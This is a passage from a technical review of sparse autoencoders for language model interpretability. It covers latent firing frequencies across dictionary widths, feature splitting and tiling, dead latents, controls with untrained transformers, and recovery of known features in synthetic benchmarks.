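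All four uses of the extra latents give the same mean firing frequency over the whole dictionary. Suppose an SAE with an L0 of 32 grows from 32,768 latents to 65,536, and the extra ones represent new features that each occur once in 100,000 tokens. Together they fire 0.33 times per token, so the original latents need to fire only 1% less often to keep L0 at 32. If each original latent instead splits in two, each of the resulting latents fires half as often as the original. The two cases therefore differ most clearly in how many latents fire above a fixed frequency, such as once per thousand tokens. That number barely changes in the first case and falls in the second.

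### Histograms at different widths

Bricken and colleagues compared histograms for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. As they added latents, they found more features and rarer ones, and concluded that they had not exhausted the features in their one-layer model. They grouped the SAEs by the strength of the L1 penalty, so L0 could vary, but it would have had to rise 256-fold from the narrowest SAE to the widest to keep the mean firing frequency constant. The growing number of interpretable latents is better evidence for their conclusion than the falling frequencies, although feature splitting also increases that number.

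Gao and colleagues used TopK to hold L0 fixed. As the dictionary grew, the histograms of firing frequency and average squared activation both peaked at lower values. The researchers describe both changes as expected.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B at six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, and counted how often each latent fired over about 20 million tokens. About 50 latents fired per token (L0) at each width, so the mean firing frequency fell from about one in 330 tokens to one in 10,500. The peak and most of the histogram moved toward lower frequencies, but a cluster of extremely frequent latents remained.

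That cluster shows that widening the dictionary divides some latents more than others, unlike the coin toss, which would divide them all equally. JumpReLU training penalizes the total number of firings, so dividing a dense latent lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction.

The narrowest SAE trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, which complicates the comparison. Even with twice the data, the average latent in the widest SAE fired only about a sixteenth as many times during training as the average latent in the narrowest.

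Because the peak's position depends on the dictionary's width, a single histogram that peaks at one in 10,000 does not mean that the model has fewer features at one in a million. If an SAE had already found all the model's features at their true frequencies, we would not expect extra latents to move the peak.

Widening the dictionary affects general latents differently in Google DeepMind's successor to Gemma Scope. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) presents SAEs for five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most uses. By the sum rule, their latents fire on average once every 4,400 to 8,700 tokens. At the same L0, latents in the 16,000-latent version would fire about 16 times as often on average.

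These SAEs use a Matryoshka loss. During training, the SAE must reconstruct the activation vector from a small group of latents alone, then from a larger group that contains the first, and so on up to the full width. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the latents at small widths as coarse and widely reused, and those at large widths as more specific. Splitting a general latent would harm the reconstruction from the smallest group, so general latents should keep firing often as the dictionary grows. The specific latents would then share the rest of L0, which should spread the histogram out more than widening an ordinary SAE does.

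### New features or pieces of old ones?

The texts that activate the extra latents show that both kinds exist. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, in the SAE with 512 latents. They found three in the SAE with 4,096 latents and many more in the one with 16,384.

One of the three latents responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The third responds to base64 strings that encode readable text, which the researchers had not expected. The digit latent predicts that the next token will not be a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The split therefore reflects information the model uses to make predictions.

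In a wider SAE, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and a hundred latents share it equally, each fires on only 0.05% of tokens, even though "the" is one of the most common words in English. These latents also promote different predictions. One that responds to "the" in machine learning text promotes words like "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

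Bricken and colleagues think the model probably represents some of these combinations separately, because this allows sharper predictions than adding the effects of "the" and of the subject. But they acknowledge that the L1 penalty may favor specific latents over general ones that combine.

Lieberum and colleagues raise a similar concern about sparsity penalties in general. If two independent features each occur on 10% of tokens, they occur together on 1%. A latent for the combination can replace two firings with one on those tokens, reducing the total from 20 to 19 firings per 100 tokens. A wide SAE may therefore learn frequent combinations of features it already has instead of new features.

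The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs also contain clear examples of new latents. Templeton and colleagues examined the latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. These included a group for earthquakes in the SAEs with 4 million and 34 million latents, but not in the SAE with 1 million. The San Francisco latents that split from one into eleven are also close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the same mixture for SAEs trained on text embeddings. It pairs each latent in a wide SAE with the most similar latent in a narrower one, judged by decoder direction. Some pairs represent the same thing, but some latents in the wide SAE share little meaning or activity with their closest match. These examples show that discovery and splitting both happen, but not how common each is across a dictionary.

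Splitting has causes other than width. Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words starting with "L" in an SAE with only about 16,000 latents, and splitting was more frequent in sparser SAEs. If L0 changes along with width, some of the splitting may come from the change in L0.

### Living latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs

The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet show that widening a dictionary can add many dead latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. All three SAEs had an L0 (the mean number of latents that fire per token) below 300, so the mean firing frequency of the living latents in each SAE was less than 300 divided by their number.

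| Latents | Dead | Living | Mean frequency of living latents, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 9,100 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 39,000 |

A 32-fold increase in dictionary width gave about 11 times as many living latents. Growth proportional to N^0.70, where N is the width, fit both the increase from 1 million to 4 million latents and the increase from 4 million to 34 million.

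This trend probably has more to do with how the SAEs were trained than with Sonnet. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 was half as wide as the widest Sonnet SAE but had more living latents, about 15.6 million by the same 10-million-token test. The models differ, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that an SAE at this scale can be trained without two-thirds of its latents dying.

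Templeton and colleagues also looked for the number of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. An SAE trained this way gets less data per latent as it gets wider, which could contribute to the rising share of dead latents.

### How an ideal SAE would divide its latents

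Michaud and colleagues asked how an SAE should divide its latents if training always found the best solution. Their model adapts Ari Brill's earlier work on how neural networks allocate capacity. Feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ latents, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on a token where it occurs. The SAE minimizes

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

In the simplest case, every feature is either present at full strength or absent. When present, a feature adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and λ if it has one, where λ < 1 is the sparsity penalty. More latents for the same feature do not reduce the loss further. The loss is therefore lowest when the N latents in a dictionary represent the N most common features, one each, so each added latent represents a new, rarer feature.

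Continuous features are different, because more latents can keep improving the reconstruction. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents. To represent this, they assume that every feature's loss falls as a power of its number of latents, and that feature frequencies follow a power law:

Lᵢ(n) = n^−β and pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

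A small β means the loss falls slowly as latents are added to a feature, so many latents can represent the same feature before further ones become nearly useless. A large α means rare features occur much less often than common ones.

At the best solution, one more latent must reduce the total loss by the same amount whichever feature receives it. Otherwise, moving a latent would help. The reduction is approximately β pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β), and setting it equal for all features gives

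nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let D be the number of features with at least one latent. The last of them has about one latent, so nᵢ is about (D/i)^γ, and the total number of latents is

N ≈ D^γ × (1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + … + 1/D^γ)

If α is less than β, γ is below 1 and the sum in parentheses grows roughly as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents captures about ten times as many features.

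If β is less than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. D then grows only as N^(1/γ), or

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times wider increases the number of features found only fivefold. About a third of the latents go to the most common feature alone, however wide the dictionary becomes.

The exponent of 0.7 happens to match the growth of living latents in the Sonnet SAEs, but the two numbers measure different things. D is the number of features, and no latents die in this model. The count of living latents in the Sonnet SAEs could include a hundred latents for the same feature.

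The SAE's overall loss does not show which case applies either. The model predicts that the loss falls as N^−α when α is smaller than β, and as N^−β when β is smaller. Gao and colleagues measured an exponent of about −0.26 on GPT-2 small, which could be either −α or −β.

The model also implies firing frequencies, although Michaud and colleagues did not derive them. If a feature's latents divide its tokens equally and fire one at a time, each has a frequency of pᵢ/nᵢ, which is proportional to pᵢ^(β/(1+β)). With β = 0.05, the latents of a feature a million times more common than another fire only about twice as often. If every feature behaved this way, the histogram would be a narrow spike. Real histograms span several orders of magnitude, so heavy tiling of every feature is unlikely, though a few features could still absorb many latents.

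### One continuous feature among millions

A single such feature could use up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated an ideal SAE in which only the most common feature is continuous and every other feature needs one latent. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

The SAE keeps adding latents to the continuous feature until the next one would help as much as finding a new feature. If n latents cover the continuous feature, this happens when

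β n^−(1+β) = D^−(1+α)

With β = 0.05, this formula reproduces the result and also gives the division at other widths.

| Width | Latents on the continuous feature | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 890,000 | 110,000 |
| 10 million | 9.4 million | 560,000 |
| 100 million | 97 million | 2.9 million |

If 97 million latents tiled the continuous feature and fired one at a time, each would fire about once in 97 million tokens, even if the feature were present on every token. About 90% of them would not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens and would count as dead, so extreme tiling would be hard to distinguish from dead latents. Real training might also never reach this solution, because each latent would fire only about 400 times in 40 billion tokens.

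### Do real features behave like this?

The derivation assumes that each latent responds to only one feature and that the directions of different features are at right angles. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds in practice. Absorption violates the first, because a latent for "short" also represents "starts with S". The second cannot hold for millions of features in GPT-2 small, because its activation vectors have only 768 dimensions and so allow at most 768 directions at right angles. The derivation uses these assumptions to add up the loss from each feature separately, so its exponents may not carry over exactly to real SAEs.

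The value of β depends on the shape of the feature. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data spread over the surfaces of spheres in different numbers of dimensions. In the higher dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05.

When the points also varied in distance from the center, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had apparently learned a latent for each of the two directions along each axis, like the opposite pairs among dense latents. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance more realistic because it corresponds to how strongly a feature is present. They call this result probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling.

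Varying strength would discourage tiling, perhaps because a latent that covers the right area at one strength covers too much or too little at another. For example, a latent with an encoder direction of length 1 and a bias of −0.9 fires within 26 degrees of that direction for points at distance 1 from the origin. At distance 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires.

They also looked for tiling in real SAEs, where it should produce many latents with nearly identical decoder directions. In Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, decoder directions were closer to their nearest neighbors than random directions would be, but very few were nearly identical. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbor at a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, one latent in each of these pairs never fired across more than 250 million tokens, and many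 of the others responded to single digits or letters. They wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a continuous feature and then lost one latent of each pair to the sparsity penalty.

In Inception-v1, an image model, a substantial fraction of SAE latents did have nearly identical neighbors. But the SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, which does little to discourage exact duplicates, so these latents may be duplicates rather than a sign of tiling. The evidence suggests that runaway tiling is uncommon in language models, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. They are unsure, for example, how an SAE would handle a continuous feature that curves through many dimensions.

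### Features too rare for any SAE so far

Even without tiling, SAEs may be unable to capture very rare features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens seems to require an SAE with a billion living latents. If the number of living latents continued to grow as N^0.70, that SAE would need about 19 billion latents in total.

Training such an SAE would also take far more data. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 8 times in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, 16 times in the data for the widest Gemma Scope SAEs, and 40 times in the data for the GPT-4 SAE. Templeton and colleagues suggest that if each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features.

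Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so learning ten times as many features would take about a hundred times the compute if the number of tokens also grew tenfold. Going from the 12 million living latents in the widest Sonnet SAE to a billion would take about 2,500 times as much, even if no latents died. Bricken and colleagues warned in 2023 that training an SAE might eventually take more compute than training the language model.

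In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the data needed grew more slowly, as about N^0.65 for GPT-4 and slightly slower for GPT-2 small. But they note that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the amount of training each latent receives would approach zero. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed k.

The total effect of these missing features depends on α. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the loss due to undiscovered features falls as D^−α. Finding 100 times as many features cuts this loss by 90% if α is 0.5, but by only 28% if α is 0.07, because most of the remaining loss is then spread over an enormous number of extremely rare features. Michaud and colleagues mention 0.07 and 0.34 as highly speculative estimates of α, based on how quickly language models improve with size.

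Some of the remaining error may not come from rare features. Gao and colleagues fit their results much better when they assumed that some error would remain however wide the SAE became. They suspect that activations contain parts with little or no structure. On random noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell only as N^−0.04, where N is the number of latents. A wide SAE could therefore use some of its latents to fit noise, and those latents would also look like rare features in a histogram.

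There is no natural point at which to stop widening the dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible activation vector, and so reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent. Each latent would fire extremely rarely, but only because it matched so few vectors. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that there may be no "correct" number of features, only descriptions at different levels of detail.

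For a known topic, a more practical approach is to train the SAE on text about it, as Anthropic and Muhamed et al. did. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of the selected text, training on the selected text gives the SAE a thousand times as many examples of the feature for the same amount of training.

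## Do networks that have learned nothing give the same distribution?

Untrained networks may produce much of the same distribution. Some words are far more common than others in the text given to a language model with random weights, and simple arithmetic shows that this alone can make latents fire at very unequal frequencies. But the question is still open, because most published experiments with untrained networks measured how interpretable the latents are or how well the SAE reconstructs activations, and did not compare histograms of firing frequency.

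### What a control can show

A random network can serve as a control because it has learned nothing. If SAEs trained on it and on a real language model have the same histogram of firing frequencies, the histogram is not evidence that the language model has learned features. The model may still have learned them, but showing this would require other evidence.

A difference between the histograms would be harder to interpret, because training a language model also changes the size and average of its activation vectors. Simon and colleagues found that a large constant offset is enough to leave most latents dead, so two histograms could differ for reasons unrelated to features.

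The mean firing frequency of a TopK SAE is k/N on any network, so only the shape of the distribution can differ between a trained network and a control. The available controls also differ in which sources of structure they leave in place.

| Control | What is random | What can still shape the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer reading real text | The language model's weights | The text and the architecture |
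| Transformer with resampled weights | The weights, but with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The text, the architecture and the scale of the trained weights |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | The language model's inputs | The trained weights |
| Noise in place of activation vectors | The SAE's inputs | The SAE's training |
| SAE with frozen random directions | Part of the SAE | The text, the trained model and the rest of the SAE |

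Researchers could also shuffle the trained weights within each matrix, which would preserve their exact values but destroy their arrangement.

### Pure noise

Suppose an untrained TopK SAE has no biases and random encoder vectors of equal length, and its inputs are random vectors equally likely to point in any direction. Nothing favors one latent over another, so each of the N latents fires on about k/N of the inputs. With 32,768 latents, 768 dimensions and k = 32, chance differences in how the encoder vectors are arranged change the frequencies by less than 1%, so the histogram is a narrow spike at one firing in 1,024 inputs.

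Training an SAE on this noise could make the frequencies less equal. Symmetry guarantees only that each latent's frequency averages k/N over many random seeds. In any single run, some latents might die and others fire more often in their place. A wide spread must therefore come either from structure in the data or from SAE training.

The structure in the data can be very simple. If the noise has a constant offset, some directions are no longer equivalent to others. In an untrained ReLU SAE without biases, a latent then fires on a fraction

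p = Φ(γz)

of inputs. Here γ and Φ have the same meaning as in Simon and colleagues' formulas, with γ comparing the size of the offset to the spread around it. Each latent has its own z, drawn from a standard bell curve. With no offset, γ is 0 and every latent fires half the time. At γ = 1, the frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At γ = 3, about 15% of latents fire on fewer than one input in 1,000, and another 15% fire on more than 999 in 1,000. Noise with an offset can therefore produce both rare and dense latents, although it contains no features to find.

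Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on centered noise, but they measured reconstruction error, not firing frequency. The error fell as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of −0.04 on noise and about −0.26 on GPT-2 small. If those exponents held at every width, halving the error would take about 14 times as many latents on GPT-2 small and about 33 million times as many on noise. GPT-2's activations clearly have structure that the noise lacks, but some of it could come from the text rather than from what the network learned. Testing a random network on text would help separate the two, but the experiment did not include one.

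### How token frequencies pass through random weights

Before a transformer's first layer, the activation vector usually depends only on the current token, so every occurrence of "the" produces the same vector and makes the same latents fire. A latent's firing frequency is then exactly the sum of the frequencies of the tokens that make it fire.

Suppose neither the language model nor the SAE has learned anything. The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, and each token has a random embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. A TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32 reads these embeddings. Each token activates a random set of 32 latents, so each latent responds to about 49 different tokens.

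The mean firing frequency is still one in 1,024, but the histogram is no longer a spike. The median latent fires on about one token in 2,000, while about 14% of latents fire on more than one in 1,000 and nearly 300 fire on more than 1% of tokens. The most common token makes up 8.8% of the text, so the 32 latents it activates all fire at least that often. The second most common token is half as frequent and activates another 32 latents, and so on. The frequencies of the most active latents therefore follow Zipf's law in steps of 32. Most of the other latents form a hump, because each one's frequency is the sum of about 49 token frequencies, which is seldom extremely small.

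The embeddings in this example are as random as the noise vectors. The only difference is that some embeddings recur much more often than others, which is enough to produce a hump with a Zipf-like right side. But almost no latent in the example fires on fewer than one token in 10,000, so the left side of its histogram is much steeper than that of the roughly symmetrical hump Gao and colleagues found in real SAEs.

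Training the SAE would change this arrangement, because common tokens contribute most to the loss and training therefore strongly favors giving each of them its own latent. A latent that fires on every occurrence of one token and nowhere else has the same frequency as that token. A dictionary of such latents would follow Zipf's law as closely as the tokens do, even with random embeddings. But these latents supply only one firing per token. With k = 32, the other 31 must come from other kinds of latents, such as ones that respond to earlier tokens in the passage or make small corrections to the reconstruction.

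Token frequencies can also survive in deeper layers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that multiplying by a matrix preserves superposition. If a vector x is a sum of a few directions, we can write it as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

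Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so an entry of z that was active on one token in 1,000 still is, however random W is.

This proof does not hold for a transformer's nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial sparse data through a small random network with a ReLU and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. At the input, SAEs needed much sparser activations for the sparse data than for Gaussian noise to reach the same reconstruction quality. The gap was much smaller at the output. Heap and colleagues infer that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs whatever their input, so some of the apparent sparsity may come from the architecture. They leave open whether this or the sparsity of text matters more in random transformers. The experiment measured sparsity and reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether the nonlinear steps preserve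 individual frequencies.

### Experiments with untrained transformers

In an early control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on their one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others, which the researchers could not make sense of, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as LaTeX or code. They concluded that training gives a model's activations richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

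That conclusion is about what the latents respond to. The histograms could still be similar, because a latent that fires only on "nature" fires equally often whether or not the transformer has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues ran a much larger test, first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the models' saved weights from before training, and on models with resampled weights. One resampled version kept the trained embeddings, so it still contained something learned. Another control used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

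Most of the SAEs used TopK with k = 32 and had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. The mean firing frequency was therefore one in 1,024 for the smallest model and one in 8,192 for the largest, in every version. The SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, and a partial repeat with a billion tokens gave similar results.

To score interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the latent had fired on highlighted tokens. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. Trained and random transformers had similar scores, while the noise control was close to chance. The individual noise-control latents that the paper presents for Pythia-6.9B scored between 0.46 and 0.57. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random transformers.

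The noise control does not test the symmetry argument, because its inputs pass through trained weights. The inputs have no preferred direction, but the weights can stretch some directions and shrink others. The control's latents, which nobody can explain, could therefore still fire at very unequal frequencies.

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference between trained and random models in how many distinct tokens a latent responds to. They measured this with entropy, which is low when one token accounts for most of a latent's activation and high when many tokens share it. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but generally stayed low throughout random ones. In all the top examples for one latent in layer 24 of a resampled Pythia-6.9B, the active token was "tasks". The trained model also had latents that covered many tokens and were still easy to explain, whereas in random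 models, latents that covered more tokens tended to have worse explanations.

If latents in a random network stay tied to single tokens, their rank-frequency curve should resemble the tokens' own curve in every layer. In a trained network, the resemblance should weaken in later layers, where one latent can cover many words and one word can activate different latents in different contexts. The curve might still be Zipf-like in those layers, but for a different reason.

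Entropy alone cannot confirm this prediction. Heap and colleagues calculated it from the examples on which each latent was most active and weighted tokens by activation strength. A latent that responded strongly only to "tasks" and weakly to thousands of other tokens would have low entropy, but it would fire far more often than the word appears.

Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others said the findings are valid but partly reflect the automated scoring method, according to a reply to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Single-token latents are easy to explain, so an average score can be high without any abstract latents. Heap and colleagues similarly argue in the later version of their paper that high average scores are insufficient evidence that SAEs find anything extra in trained models, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

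Comparing the histograms directly would take little more work, since the experiments on Pythia-70M took about one GPU-hour for each version of the model. Researchers could count how often each latent fires on the same text in the trained and random versions, then compare each latent's frequency with the frequency of the token that activates it most.

### Freezing the SAE's directions

A different set of controls keeps the trained language model and randomizes parts of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some weights fixed at or kept near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions. Another let them change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third froze the encoder directions, so training could change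 only the decoder and the level of input at which latents fire.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. "Concept detection" is the accuracy of identifying a concept from a single latent, where guessing would score 0.5. "Fact editing" tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output without affecting others.

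| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues found that, across the two models and three layers they tested, fully trained SAEs had significantly better explained variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons, better concept detection in 21 and better fact editing in 20. Their description of the restricted SAEs as matching the fully trained ones is therefore too strong. Their narrower conclusion, that a good score on these tests does not prove that an SAE has found the model's features, is better supported.

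The SAEs whose decoder directions stay near their random start can still learn a great deal about the directions in the activations. A decoder direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The encoder determines when each latent fires, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when to fire, and its histogram would not show what happens without learning. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control, but it can still adjust its thresholds, and the trained model and the text can make some random directions active more often than others.

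Korznikov and colleagues report only one firing-frequency result for these SAEs, the share of latents that are dead, meaning they fire on fewer than one token in a million. The share was 0.1% with full training, 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder. The average latent in the Gemma SAEs fires about once in 460 tokens, so these figures describe only the far left edge of the histogram.

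Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs for CLIP, an image model, with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. They selected latents that fire less than 0.1% of the time from both kinds, so a latent can evidently fire rarely without training. Some of the trained latents responded to clearer concepts, but many in the middle layers were as ambiguous as the random ones.

Ayonrinde's check on GPT-2 comes closer to the missing comparison. The frequencies were partly Zipf-like even before the SAE was trained, but GPT-2 itself was already trained. Running the same check on an untrained GPT-2 would show how much of the initial curve comes from the text and the architecture.

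### Following the frequencies through training

Researchers can also look for when the histogram takes shape during a language model's training. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trains SAEs suitable for this, one at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240. All six use TopK with 32,768 latents and k = 32, so their mean firing frequency is always one in 1,024, and any change in the histogram would be a change in shape. The study uses the SAEs to trace what information the model encodes.

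Applying one SAE to every training stage would be simpler but could be misleading. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE fitted to the final version of Pythia-160M failed on early versions. Separate SAEs for each of 32 stages worked at their own stage, but they had a much higher L0 than a dictionary trained on all the stages together. These dictionaries describe the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token, which has one row per vocabulary item. A latent's frequency would therefore be the share of the vocabulary it fires on, rather than the share of running text, so these results can't replace a histogram of activations.

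If the histogram already had its final shape at step 10, the text and architecture would be a more likely explanation than learning. If the shape changed gradually as the model learned, the cause could still be a change in the offset or scale of the activations. Centering and rescaling the activations at each step before training the SAEs would help rule that out.

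## Can a sparse autoencoder recover frequencies that are known in advance?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover known frequencies only partly. When researchers train SAEs on artificial data with known features, the SAEs usually learn the common features and often miss the rare ones. Even a latent that points in almost exactly the right direction can fire much more often than its feature occurs.

Nobody knows how often features truly occur in a real language model, so researchers can check a latent's frequency against the true frequency only in artificial data. They invent a list of features and give each one a direction, a frequency and a typical size. For each sample, which stands in for a token, they randomly choose which features are present and add up their directions, each multiplied by its size. They train an SAE on the resulting vectors alone and then compare its latents with the features.

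### Scoring the match

Korznikov and colleagues score each feature by the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any latent's decoder direction. This is simple, but one latent can count as the match for several features. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, avoid the problem by pairing latents and features one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total similarity, and then averaging over the pairs. *SynthSAEBench* uses the same pairing. (Both papers have a score called MCC, but in *SynthSAEBench* it compares directions, and in *Beyond SAEs* it compares activations.)

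None of these direction scores involves frequency. But *SynthSAEBench* also treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its direction, and combines the detector's precision and recall into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent's firing frequency is its feature's frequency times recall divided by precision, so F1 limits how far the two frequencies can differ. A latent with an F1 of 0.88 fires between 0.79 and 1.27 times as often as its feature occurs. That error would hardly show on a histogram covering several powers of ten. But a latent can have the right frequency without detecting its feature accurately. If its precision and recall are both 50%, it fires exactly as often as the feature occurs but is wrong half the times it fires.

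### The common features come first

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. They set L0 to 20, the true average number of features per sample. In one version of the data, every feature occurred in 0.625% of samples. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one in 320,000 to one in 16, with equally many features in each tenfold range. Features occurred independently of one another in both versions.

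The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally frequent, but 43% when their frequencies differed, and almost all of those were among the more frequent features. Only the frequencies had changed, so they must have caused the drop. If the SAE recovered exactly the most common 43%, it missed every feature with a frequency below about 1 in 1,100.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features when frequencies were unequal. They recovered almost none when frequencies were equal, so unequal frequencies cannot be the main reason they fail. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on the number of active latents in each sample allows fewer alternative solutions.

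Despite these differences, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance when the frequencies were unequal. The most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all feature occurrences, so leaving out the rest has very little effect on reconstruction. The most common 8% account for only about 55%, so the three weaker SAEs must have reconstructed many of the other occurrences with latents that match no single feature.

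The features in this test share only 100 dimensions, so they interfere with each other unusually strongly. Even a latent whose direction exactly matches a feature receives some input when that feature is absent, because the 20 or so features that are present overlap with that direction by chance. On a typical sample, more than 50 absent features would look at least as strong as a present feature of size 1. In *SynthSAEBench*, which has 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives far fewer than one. Failure in 100 dimensions is therefore weak evidence that SAEs fail on language models, whose activation vectors have many more dimensions.

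### Making the frequencies more unequal

Choi and colleagues used 768 dimensions and varied the number of features and the Zipf exponent, which ranged from 0 (all features equally common) to 1. The features were again independent, and each SAE had as many latents as features.

They scaled the frequencies to give an expected 60 active features per sample. With an exponent of 1, this would give the six most common features frequencies above 100%. Capping those at 100% lowers the average to about 50 active features per sample, so the average is not quite constant across the comparison.

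The table shows the average cosine similarity between paired latents and features.

| Zipf exponent | ReLU, 3,072 features | TopK, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features | TopK, 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 features, unequal frequencies hurt both types of SAE, but ReLU SAEs much more. With 12,288 features, they help TopK SAEs. When all 12,288 features were equally common, the TopK SAE scored 0.18, only slightly above the score for random directions, so it learned almost nothing. Unequal frequencies probably make some features common enough to learn. An average of 0.36 would result if about a quarter of the features had a perfect match and the rest matched only by chance, but the averages do not show which features had a perfect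 match.

More unequal feature frequencies also led to more dead latents. With 12,288 features, no TopK latents were dead at an exponent of 0, but 14% were at an exponent of 1. The SAE still had features left to learn, since thousands had no good match and even the rarest occurred about once in 2,000 samples.

A shortage of examples does not explain these failures. The researchers trained on a million samples, in which the rarest feature would occur about 490 times. Their own method, ConSDL, reached a similarity of 0.92 in the same setting. It has no encoder, and instead calculates the best activations for each sample in many small steps before every update to the dictionary. The samples therefore contained enough information to find most of the features. (On activations from real models, ConSDL took roughly ten times as long to train as a TopK SAE.)

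The ReLU SAE with 3,072 features and an exponent of 0.5 gives the most direct evidence about frequencies. It found nearly every direction, with an average similarity of 0.97. But about 113 of its latents fired on each sample when only 60 features were present, so on average its latents fired almost twice as often as the features occurred.

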